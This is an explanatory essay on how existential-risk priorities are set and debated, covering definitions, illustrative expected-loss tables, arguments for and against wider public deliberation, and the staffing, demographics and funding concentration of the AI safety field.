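# Who debates existential-risk priorities, what limits the debate, and how it could be widened

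## What is there to debate about existential-risk priorities, and who says the debate is too small?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. Nobody can work equally hard on every threat, so governments, foundations and researchers have to choose which ones to tackle first, how much to spend on them and how much risk to accept. Those choices are existential-risk priorities. A number of writers think that too few people debate them, or that the debate is poor.

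The term "existential risk" goes back to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who sorted risks in *Existential Risks* by how many people they threaten and how severe the harm would be. He called a risk existential if it threatens everyone and would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his view, neither a conventional world war nor a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan qualifies, because humanity could eventually recover from either. In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a bad world order with no way out.

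A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, which need not threaten extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, notes that the category lacks "a single crisp definition". Some writers count existential risks as one kind of global catastrophic risk. Benjamin Todd (2017), in *The case for reducing existential risk*, separates the two, using "global catastrophe" for an event that leaves open the possibility of recovery. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe on either usage, but an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt.

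A debate can be "too small" because it isn't wide enough or because it isn't deliberative enough. It is wide if people of many countries, occupations and outlooks take part. It is deliberative if participants get balanced information, hear opposing reasons and have time to change their minds. A referendum after a month of slogans is wide but not very deliberative, while a good seminar of twelve specialists is deliberative but includes only a narrow range of people.

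### Four questions inside one

Deciding which existential risk should come first involves at least four questions: how likely each threat is, how bad each outcome would be, how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and who should decide. People who agree on one question can disagree completely on another.

Likelihood is the closest of them to a scientific question, though the estimates are uncertain. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom wrote that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. One of his sources was an informal poll of mostly academic experts, whose median estimate for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He warned that the respondents might not represent experts more widely.

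How bad an outcome would be is partly a moral question. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. He saw a far larger gap between the two wars, because only the second ends all the history that might have followed. Philosophers have other reasons for caring about that history. Robert Adams, for example, appeals to loyalty to a shared human project rather than a sum of future lives. But James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, so long as it isn't too soon.

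In an invented example, threat A has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and threat B has a 20% chance of killing 800 million of them. The expected loss is 80 million deaths from A and 160 million from B, so B ranks higher if only these deaths count. The order could change depending on what else one counts.

| Assumption | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Comes first |
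|---|---|---|---|
| Only present lives count | 80 million | 160 million | B |
| A trillion possible future lives count too, and the world recovers from B | 10.08 billion | 160 million | A |
| As above, but B, if it happens, has a 5% chance of ending those future lives as well | 10.08 billion | 10.16 billion | B, narrowly |

The top two rows differ only in how much they value future people, and a small difference is enough to change the ranking. Anyone who gives a possible future life more than 0.8% of the weight of a present one will put A first. A trillion future lives is not an extravagant figure in this literature. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion more lives, ten thousand times as many, if a billion people at a time lived on it for another billion years. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth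 at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, though he concedes in a note that ethical theories of this kind have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

The bottom row reverses the order again, this time because of a factual dispute over whether civilisation would recover from losing a tenth of its people. That is a question for historians, agronomists and engineers, and the answer can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

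Even an agreed ranking of threats doesn't settle where the money should go. Suppose a sum of money would halve the chance of B, from 20% to 10%, but would only cut the chance of A from 1% to 0.995%. It would prevent 80 million expected deaths if spent on B and about 50 million expected losses if spent on A, assuming that all trillion future lives count in full and that the world would recover from B. So the money should go to B, although A is the worse threat. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002, when he wrote that a risk is more serious if our actions can make a real difference to its probability.

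Judging whether a risk is acceptable also means weighing benefits. Suppose threat A is the side effect of a technology that would certainly save 100 million people alive today. Someone who counts only present lives could accept the technology, since 100 million lives saved outweighs an expected loss of 80 million, but someone who also counts future lives would be appalled. Another person might refuse it because 8 billion people would bear the risk without having been asked.

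That objection is about who decides, a question that remains even when people agree on the probabilities and values. Bostrom, for example, imagines a country that refuses to control tiny self-replicating machines capable of destroying the biosphere, and argues that a powerful state or coalition might then have to strike first, without waiting for the world's consent. Someone could accept his estimate of the danger and still ask who authorized that state or coalition to act.

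### The calls for more debate

Writers who ask for more discussion don't all agree on what should be discussed. In his 2002 recommendations, Bostrom calls first for research and then for public awareness, so that "constructive political debate about possible countermeasures" can take place. He takes the priority itself as established. He also wants people to think about pre-emptive action well before any crisis, because "without some degree of public support democracies will find it difficult to act decisively". The public's role here is mostly to understand and support the necessary steps.

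In a short passage of his 2013 paper, Bostrom considers the democratic view that informed deliberation among everyone affected should settle public policy. He writes that this view would also favour reducing existential risk if most of the world's people would come to support such policies after reasonable deliberation. He calls that condition plausible but offers no evidence for it. It may well be right, since few people favour extinction. But a majority for reducing existential risk would still leave open which risk to reduce, how much to sacrifice for it and who should make the sacrifice, and the two invented threats differed on those points.

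Another part of the same paper supports a better argument for debate. Bostrom admits that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. Extinction is a matter of fact, but he also counts futures in which humanity survives, masters every technology and makes dismal use of it, and somebody has to judge what "dismal" means. He adds that our present understanding of what is valuable may be confused, so he wants philosophical deliberation to continue while humanity keeps its options open. If he is right about the confusion, a small group with similar training and tastes seems a poor choice to do all of the judging, though he does not draw that conclusion himself.

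Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asks why people don't discuss survival more as civilisation's first priority. His answer is that many haven't noticed how much the situation has changed since the invention of nuclear weapons. He cites a survey by the researcher Spencer Greenberg in which over 30% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below one in ten million. But the survey results are too inconsistent to support this explanation well. Todd reports in his notes that the median answer was one in ten million in the first survey and one in a hundred in one of its replications, while a version with no time limit produced a median of 75%. In 2022 he commented that if he were rewriting the piece, he would try to avoid discussing what people believe by default, because the surveys vary so much.

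Ord calls the question of whether humanity will survive its own technology "our most urgent public concern", because within a century people acquired the means to destroy themselves, and their foresight and institutions haven't kept up. He came to the subject from work on global poverty, and judges the risks to humanity's future to be as real and urgent as present suffering, "yet even more neglected". He thinks much depends on how quickly people understand and accept their new responsibilities. Like Bostrom, he mainly hopes that the public will see the stakes, which his book sets out to show.

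Another paper called *Existential Risks*, from New Zealand and published in the journal *Policy Quarterly*, argues for engaging the New Zealand public to find out what value society places on future lives and their protection. It includes calculations of how many present and future New Zealanders such risks threaten, but it does not treat the weight of the future lives as known. It argues that a just way of allocating resources has to consider future generations and also "account for solidarity with the present", and these can conflict. In the invented example, this amounts to asking citizens which row of the table matches their values. Of all these calls, this one most clearly gives the public a decision to make, though it covers only one country and one of the four questions.

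By 2025 the question of acceptable risk had become more prominent, largely because of AI. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) lists several "buried questions" that societies have put off, including which existential risks are acceptable in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Lahlou argues that information and complexity arrive faster than citizens and institutions can absorb them, and that AI makes this overload worse. If so, more discussion could add to it. The paper draws on other people's research and does not measure overload itself, so its explanation of why the questions stay buried is better read as a hypothesis.

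Other proposals would give the public some power over the answer. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have called for a more democratic study of existential risk. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made strong public support a condition for building AI that outperforms humans. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang have proposed a citizens' assembly on AI.

### Dung beetles and the evidence of neglect

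Several of these calls rely on the claim that the subject is neglected, and the best-known evidence for that is a joking comparison with research on insects. In 2002 Bostrom remarked that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. In 2013 he supplied a chart, based on an August 2012 search of the academic index Scopus, that compared the number of papers on "human extinction" with the numbers on "dung beetle", "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate". Human extinction came last by a wide margin. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the comparison "a bit high-handed".

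*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, disputes Bostrom's evidence that there is little research on human extinction. It reads his chart as showing about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction, and reports new searches from March 2020. Scopus returned 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. JSTOR, an archive mainly of the humanities and social sciences, returned 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide". Each database returned just over 100 results for "existential risk". The chapter concludes that Bostrom mistook the rarity of his own vocabulary for a scarcity of research.

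This criticism is fair, and Bostrom had partly conceded it in a note to the 2013 paper, where he wrote that treatments of existential risk as such are rare but that "a great deal of academic literature" bears on the individual risks. A specialist on nuclear winter or smallpox may never write "human extinction" in a title, so counting that phrase misses her work.

But the figure of 66,809 is almost certainly a large overcount, just as Bostrom's was an undercount. The same JSTOR search gave 134,089 results for "extinction" alone, which would mean that about half the documents mentioning extinction were about human extinction. In Scopus the share was about one in 1,400. JSTOR probably searched whole texts and returned every document containing both words, including, say, an article on how human hunters drove a bird to extinction. That would also explain why human extinction got more results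 than genocide, which is hard to believe of the literature itself.

The counts support only limited claims by either side. They show that few scholars wrote about existential risk under that name, and that the field was still small in 2020. Papers on human extinction at least doubled in under eight years, but so did papers on dung beetles, which suggests that the field did not grow faster than dung beetle research. The counts can't show how much thought has gone into preventing the separate disasters, or how much would be enough.

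People also disagree about what counts as an existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's definition excludes genocide because genocide destroys a people, not the species. It argues that genocide should count even on Bostrom's terms, since those who commit it seek to permanently remake the human condition. It adds that existential-risk researchers have ignored a huge body of work on preventing genocide, including Indigenous scholarship. Bostrom did say that calling a risk "endurable" doesn't make it acceptable or minor. But he also wrote that the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole, and descendants of the survivors might understandably want a say in the definition.

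The number of papers is a poor measure of who takes part in the debate. A hundred papers could come from a hundred independent scholars in thirty countries, or from a dozen colleagues who read each other's drafts.

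## Why should more people have a say, and what speaks against it?

The best-known complaint about existential-risk research is that its founders shared a moral outlook. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small group with unusual values shaped the field, and that these values now influence decisions that affect everyone. Both worked in the field when they wrote it, one at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

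### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the founding outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it mainly to Bostrom's early papers. It combines three doctrines. Transhumanism is the view that going beyond present human biology, towards longer and richer "posthuman" lives, is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the most total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Someone who accepts all three will think that an advanced civilisation could contain vast numbers of happy beings, and that protecting this possibility matters more than almost anything else. Few writers match this description in every respect, and Cremer and Kemp call it an ideal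 type.

Cremer and Kemp next argue that most people don't think this way. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They are probably right that few people hold all of these views. Some of the views may be more popular, since they also mention a study that found some support, depending on context, for adding future people.

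They then argue that the standard definitions have these values built in. In Bostrom's 2013 classification, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Both a nuclear war that killed everyone next year and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would count. Many people would accept the second outcome. CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay by a co-author of *Calamity Theory*, points out another oddity, which is that the "intelligent life" in Bostrom's definition might one day mean machines.

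Ord's definition looks more neutral because it leaves humanity's "potential" open. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because you can't identify the threats to something before you know what it is. They allow that this is less of a problem for extinction, which almost everyone would want to avoid, than for the other futures that count as existential catastrophes under his definition.

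These concerns matter mainly because the field's ideas reach policymakers. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risk, the British prime minister had cited Ord, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the UK government. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord considers AI the greatest risk but recommends research into making it safe without calling for it to be delayed or stopped. They also worry about Bostrom's "vulnerable world" paper, which discusses making every citizen wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones in case technology makes mass destruction easy. Some readers take the paper as a thought experiment, but it appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and Bostrom promoted it in a TED talk.

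The complaint that the field never wants to stop a technology is now out of date, at least for AI, because the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a halt to development.

### What they proposed, and the replies

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different possible societies. This would make disagreements between, say, a volcanologist and a moral philosopher easier for others to follow. They also ask researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and to borrow methods from disaster research, which covers people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard itself. Their boldest proposal, in the book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), would give citizens power over policy recommendations, which would go through deliberative assemblies and then "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary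 citizens".

*Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post by the paper's authors, reports that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish the paper and whether funders would punish them. The post gives only their side of the dispute.

A more substantial reply is that people can oppose extinction without accepting transhumanism, total utilitarianism or strong longtermism; a mother has reason enough if she wants her children to grow old. Cremer and Kemp largely grant this. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, without counting the people who would never be born.

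But the doctrines can still change which risk comes first. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives an example. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. A government that wants to save people now alive would therefore spend heavily on preventing nuclear war. A government with the same budget that cared above all about the far future would probably move some of that money to AI and pandemics. So the reply shows that ordinary morality is enough to justify preventing extinction, but not that the field's priorities would be the same without the three doctrines.

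Some of the field's own researchers took up part of the criticism. Futerman and colleagues (2023), in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, called for a greater variety of methods, disciplines, countries and moral views. Eighteen people signed it after a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge centres held in May that year. They argued that there is too little evidence to justify relying on a single approach, that disagreement produces ideas nobody would reach alone, and that reducing risk requires political coalitions. They also did not want a few funders to keep deciding which approaches get support. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

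Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people in the field, criticised the statement. One asked the signatories to specify which perspectives the field lacked and which it should keep excluding. Another said that if differences really are a strength, the field should recruit more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. He suspected that the signatories only wanted the kinds of diversity the left favours. Gideon Futerman, the statement's main author, replied that he didn't want racists or homophobes in the community either, and that its limits would need to be negotiated. He added that conservative thought could contribute a lot, for instance a theory of existential risk based on Edmund Burke.

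The second commenter had a point, because if the organisers of a diverse group choose its members, their own idea of diversity will decide who gets in. They could avoid this by drawing names by lot from the whole population, which would include Trump supporters roughly in proportion to their numbers. But a lottery is a poor way to hire researchers, and the statement is mainly about research. Hiring more anthropologists might improve the research, but it wouldn't give voters any influence over what governments do with it.

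### Legitimacy, knowledge and durability

The simplest argument for giving the public some influence is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Practice can be far from this principle. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the people it would kill have no say in the decision. Cremer and Kemp quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up the telephone "and in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead".

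This argument from legitimacy is most convincing when somebody creates a danger to gain a benefit, as the builders of a risky technology do. It is less convincing for natural threats, since few people would insist on a referendum before a space agency deflected an asteroid. If exposure to a risk entitles people to a say, a national vote is never enough, because an engineered pandemic, for example, would cross borders. That is a reason to include foreigners, although no existing institution could give all of them a vote.

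Another argument is that wider groups make fewer mistakes. Cremer and Kemp rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose models suggest that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of individually better ones. They also draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who extends the idea to democracies. The mechanism is plausible, because similar people get stuck in similar places and someone who searches differently can find a way forward. The dung beetle chart is a small example, since it took critics from the humanities to spot its flaw.

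But the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on what counts as a better solution, and people who argue about existential-risk priorities often don't. Diversity may help a group estimate the chance of a laboratory leak, but it can't settle how much a future life is worth. The real-world evidence is also indirect. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, which supports democracy in general but doesn't show that assemblies would choose well between AI safety and pandemic prevention. They add that many people think citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This suggests that the public takes risks seriously but, if those critics are right, can worry about the wrong ones.

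A more modest reason for involving citizens, given in the same passage, is that they would block extreme measures. They would need no expertise to do this, and it is hard to imagine a random group of people agreeing to sacrifice a billion living humans for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation.

The remaining argument is that policies last longer when the public supports them. Shulman and Thornley report that Joe Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but that this money was no longer in the bill when it became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The money was dropped even though Covid was still a recent memory. A public that had debated pandemic risk might have defended it, though this is a guess.

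Policies that the public never debated can still survive for decades if a powerful institution wants to keep them. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which left little time for a national debate, and Cremer and Kemp note that its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. The president's power to launch nuclear weapons has lasted even longer. Public support probably matters most for measures like pandemic prevention, which cost money every year and have few organised defenders.

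### The case against

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists several kinds, including data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. The most troublesome kind for a public debate is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea can increase the risk even if the idea is no secret.

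A debate about priorities draws attention to the risks it compares. Anyone who argues that preventing engineered pandemics deserves more money than preventing nuclear war also tells people that engineered pandemics might kill more of them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise, and Shulman and Thornley say that many more people have the necessary ability today. Only one of them would need to pick up the idea from the debate, and it could not be withdrawn once it was public.

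Data hazards are the easier objection to answer. Citizens can decide how much to spend on pandemic prevention without seeing a genetic sequence, just as they can debate a defence budget without knowing the launch codes. The attention hazard remains, but it has shrunk because popular books and TED talks already describe the main threats. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp say it is doubtful that American nuclear secrecy helped stop the weapons from spreading, and that it weakened democratic control over the people who built them. Caution about details is sensible, but if the same few experts decide both what is dangerous to discuss and what to do about it, nobody else can check their judgment.

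Sceptics also doubt that the public knows enough. Even specialists struggle with these questions. Shulman and Thornley mention that in one survey, small changes of wording had an implausibly large effect on machine-learning researchers' forecasts. They also report a dispute over whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. If experts are this unsure, the sceptics argue, a vote among people who have never studied these subjects would only add noise.

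This is a good argument against letting the public vote on probabilities, but it doesn't apply to how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit, where a physicist has no special authority. In practice, the two questions are hard to keep apart, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten million will reasonably want to spend less on preventing it than someone who thinks it is one in ten. So citizens would need a good briefing before they decided anything. Researchers have tried this, and how people performed is evidence of whether a briefing is enough.

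A campaign to widen the debate might destroy the lasting support it was meant to build if it turns existential risk into a partisan issue. Partisanship may be a worse problem than public ignorance. While an issue is obscure, politicians of any party can support it without annoying their voters. Once it becomes a mark of party loyalty, many people will adopt their party's view, and every election could reverse the country's priorities.

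Keeping the debate small doesn't make it neutral, though. A commenter on the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* claimed that almost all effective altruists would probably vote Labour or Democrat. A field like that could look partisan to conservatives long before any party adopted its cause. Parties will take sides anyway once safety rules start to cost somebody money. The most organisers can do is bring in people from all parties before the parties settle on their positions. Even that may fail, and this objection has the least satisfying answer of the five.

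Publicity might also speed up a race to build a powerful technology. An ambitious government that hears a warning that some technology could give its owner control of the world also learns that the technology is worth having. Companies and countries in such a race have reason to cut corners, and the ones that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley describe this problem for advanced AI, although they don't blame publicity for it.

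The worry is serious for a weapon that nobody else has thought of, but much less so for AI, which its own developers advertise. An open debate can also lead to restraint. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty then banned the hostile use of such techniques. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty discouraged further research. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because weather weapons were never as tempting as advanced AI.

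Finally, most of the people affected can't take part. If a trillion people might live in the future, even a vote that included all 8 billion people alive today would leave out more than 99% of those affected. Voters could knowingly choose benefits for themselves and leave the danger to their descendants. Someone who takes future people seriously might therefore prefer to let a few conscientious experts decide rather than a selfish majority.

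But future people didn't elect the experts either, so the choice is between two imperfect sets of representatives. There is some evidence that ordinary people can represent future generations. In a study that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that voters will think about their descendants, but the prompts all pushed in one direction, and a fair debate would also include people arguing the other side.

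### What cost-benefit analysis leaves open

Much of this dispute may be avoidable. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set catastrophe policy, as they already do for road safety and pollution. They don't expect citizens to accept what strong longtermism implies. If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any reduction in existential risk is worth almost any sacrifice today. A government that believed this might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. It would soon lose most voters' support, so a democracy could not sustain such a policy. Shulman and Thornley consider this a moral problem as well as a practical one.

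Their own calculation starts with a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, better laboratory safety, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, or five in every nine. The package would therefore save about 180,000 American lives on average.

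They value those lives at $7 million each, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, and get $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth the money even without counting the benefit to future generations. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

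The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by appealing to judgment rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, and removing a twentieth of that seems achievable. But if Ord's numbers are ten times too high, the package would have to remove more than half of the risk to have the same effect, and Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could check his numbers. So the method doesn't need the three doctrines, but it still depends heavily on estimates from a small circle of people.

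A longtermist might call the contrast unfair, because you can believe that future people count equally and still think a government may demand only so much of the living, just as people who value foreigners' lives equally rarely want to ruin their own country to save them. That seems right, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how large a reduction in risk it should expect for a billion dollars. It can use cost-benefit analysis for that, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting it. The most effective measures would pass the test anyway, and later ones add less because they overlap with those already in place. Suppose safer research and wastewater monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the other only a quarter of a point.

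Even if governments adopted this method, the public would still have a lot to decide, including which discount rate to use and whether to count foreign lives. Using a rate of 3% instead of 7% would raise the cautious estimate from $646 billion to about $945 billion. The monetary value placed on a life comes partly from what people will pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or what extra wages they want for dangerous work, and it isn't obvious that this shows what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 5 billion people at once. A favourable total also doesn't settle who may impose a risk on whom. The hypothetical technology that saves 100 million lives would pass the test even if nobody had consented to the risk.

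Shulman and Thornley deliberately let public opinion decide how much governments should spend on some measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation. These measures would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they argue that governments should still fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, and that longtermists should try to increase that willingness by persuasion. If each American paid $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges. The $5 is only an illustration, and the real figure would depend on what people thought after hearing the case for refuges and the case for spending the money on something else.

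## Who takes part in the debate today?

In September 2025, AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, forecasting or campaigning. These rough estimates are based mostly on the organisations' websites and are probably too low. They include 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, for example, while one of its researchers puts the number at about 18. They also leave out academics who study the same problems under another name, but even if the true total were three times as high, the field would employ fewer people than a large hospital.

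Most of these organisations are in the United States or Britain. Only about 45 of the 1,100 are Chinese, although the count missed several groups in China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), has a similar imbalance. It lists 33 writers, 31 of them with an institution, and only one of those institutions, Beijing's Concordia AI, is based outside Europe and North America. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated experts to advise the writers, but these experts commented on drafts and so had less influence than the writers.

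### The professionals

Much of what is known about the age, sex and education of people in the field comes from surveys of effective altruists. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, supplied many of the field's early staff and much of its money. Rethink Charity's 2019 survey received 2,513 valid responses. Most respondents were aged 25 to 34, 71% were male, 87% were white and 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Over 90% had a degree or were studying for one, and a fifth had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 20 universities. *EA Survey 2024* still found about twice as many men as women and people of other genders. London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the main hubs, and the share living in Washington had been rising.

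These surveys are only a proxy, because many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or farm animals. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a smaller survey of 51 people closer to the subject, of whom 32 were men, 14 were women and 5 didn't say. Twenty-five worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and none worked in government. The government figure is out of date, because Britain's AI Security Institute opened later that year and alone accounts for about 75 of the 1,100 staff in the 2025 count.

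The field's leaders tend to share an outlook as well as a background. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who answered in February 2026 and agreed to share their responses. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. One commenter objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment" with the views common at two of the field's office hubs, and the person who replied conceded that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The estimate is therefore good evidence of what influential people in AI safety believe, but weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

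Most new recruits enter through fellowships, which are highly selective. MATS, one of the best known, began with five fellows and now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Together, such programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice the field's workforce a year earlier. This growth could bring in people with different training, but only if those choosing the fellows want them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the fellowships reproduce the field's narrow range of methods.

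The philosophers who founded the field have lost their best-known research institute. Oxford University closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, nineteen years after he founded it. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from hiring and raising money since 2020. Much of its work continued elsewhere, including at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute and had about 40 staff by 2025.

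The biggest change was in who employs the researchers. Work on the largest questions moved from a philosophy faculty to independent nonprofits, grantmakers and AI companies, and people now move easily between them. In 2025 three senior thinkers on AI strategy left Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder. Tom Davidson went to Forethought and Ajeya Cotra to METR, both nonprofits, and Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic. The Oxford institute's closure may have reduced independence less than it seems, because the institute had itself relied on large grants from Coefficient Giving.

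### Who pays

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each main philanthropic funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and was likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
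| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Others listed | $7 million | $78 million |

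On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 54% in 2026. Some grants may appear twice, and the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. The forecast for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain because the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November 2026.

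Funding is also somewhat more concentrated than the apparent drop in Coefficient's share suggests, because one donor can finance several funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63 million in grants. Moskovitz paid for $29 million of this, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the rest. Both men also contributed to a new fund called Lightcone Commons. An applicant rejected by one fund can try another, but the same donor may finance both, though with different advisers.

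Those advisers matter a great deal because donors rarely read the applications themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, tells applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed may be worth having if powerful AI is close, but it also means that two people can settle a question of priorities very quickly.

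A budget like this is already a ranking of risks. In 2025, by its own narrower count, Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, more than five times the $65 million it committed to biosecurity. That ratio could be right, since AI safety might offer better projects or biosecurity might have other sources of money. But a citizen who thinks pandemics should come first has no obvious way to contest it except by persuading the people who made the decision.

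### Does the money shape what people study or say?

Several kinds of evidence suggest that it does, though none is conclusive. Jack Lewars, who advises rich donors, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that many of Coefficient Giving's grantees could not replace its funding if it withdrew. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He admits a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory business and a small fund that could gain if donors spread their money around. His anecdote is still believable, because any organisation with one large customer asks what that customer will think.

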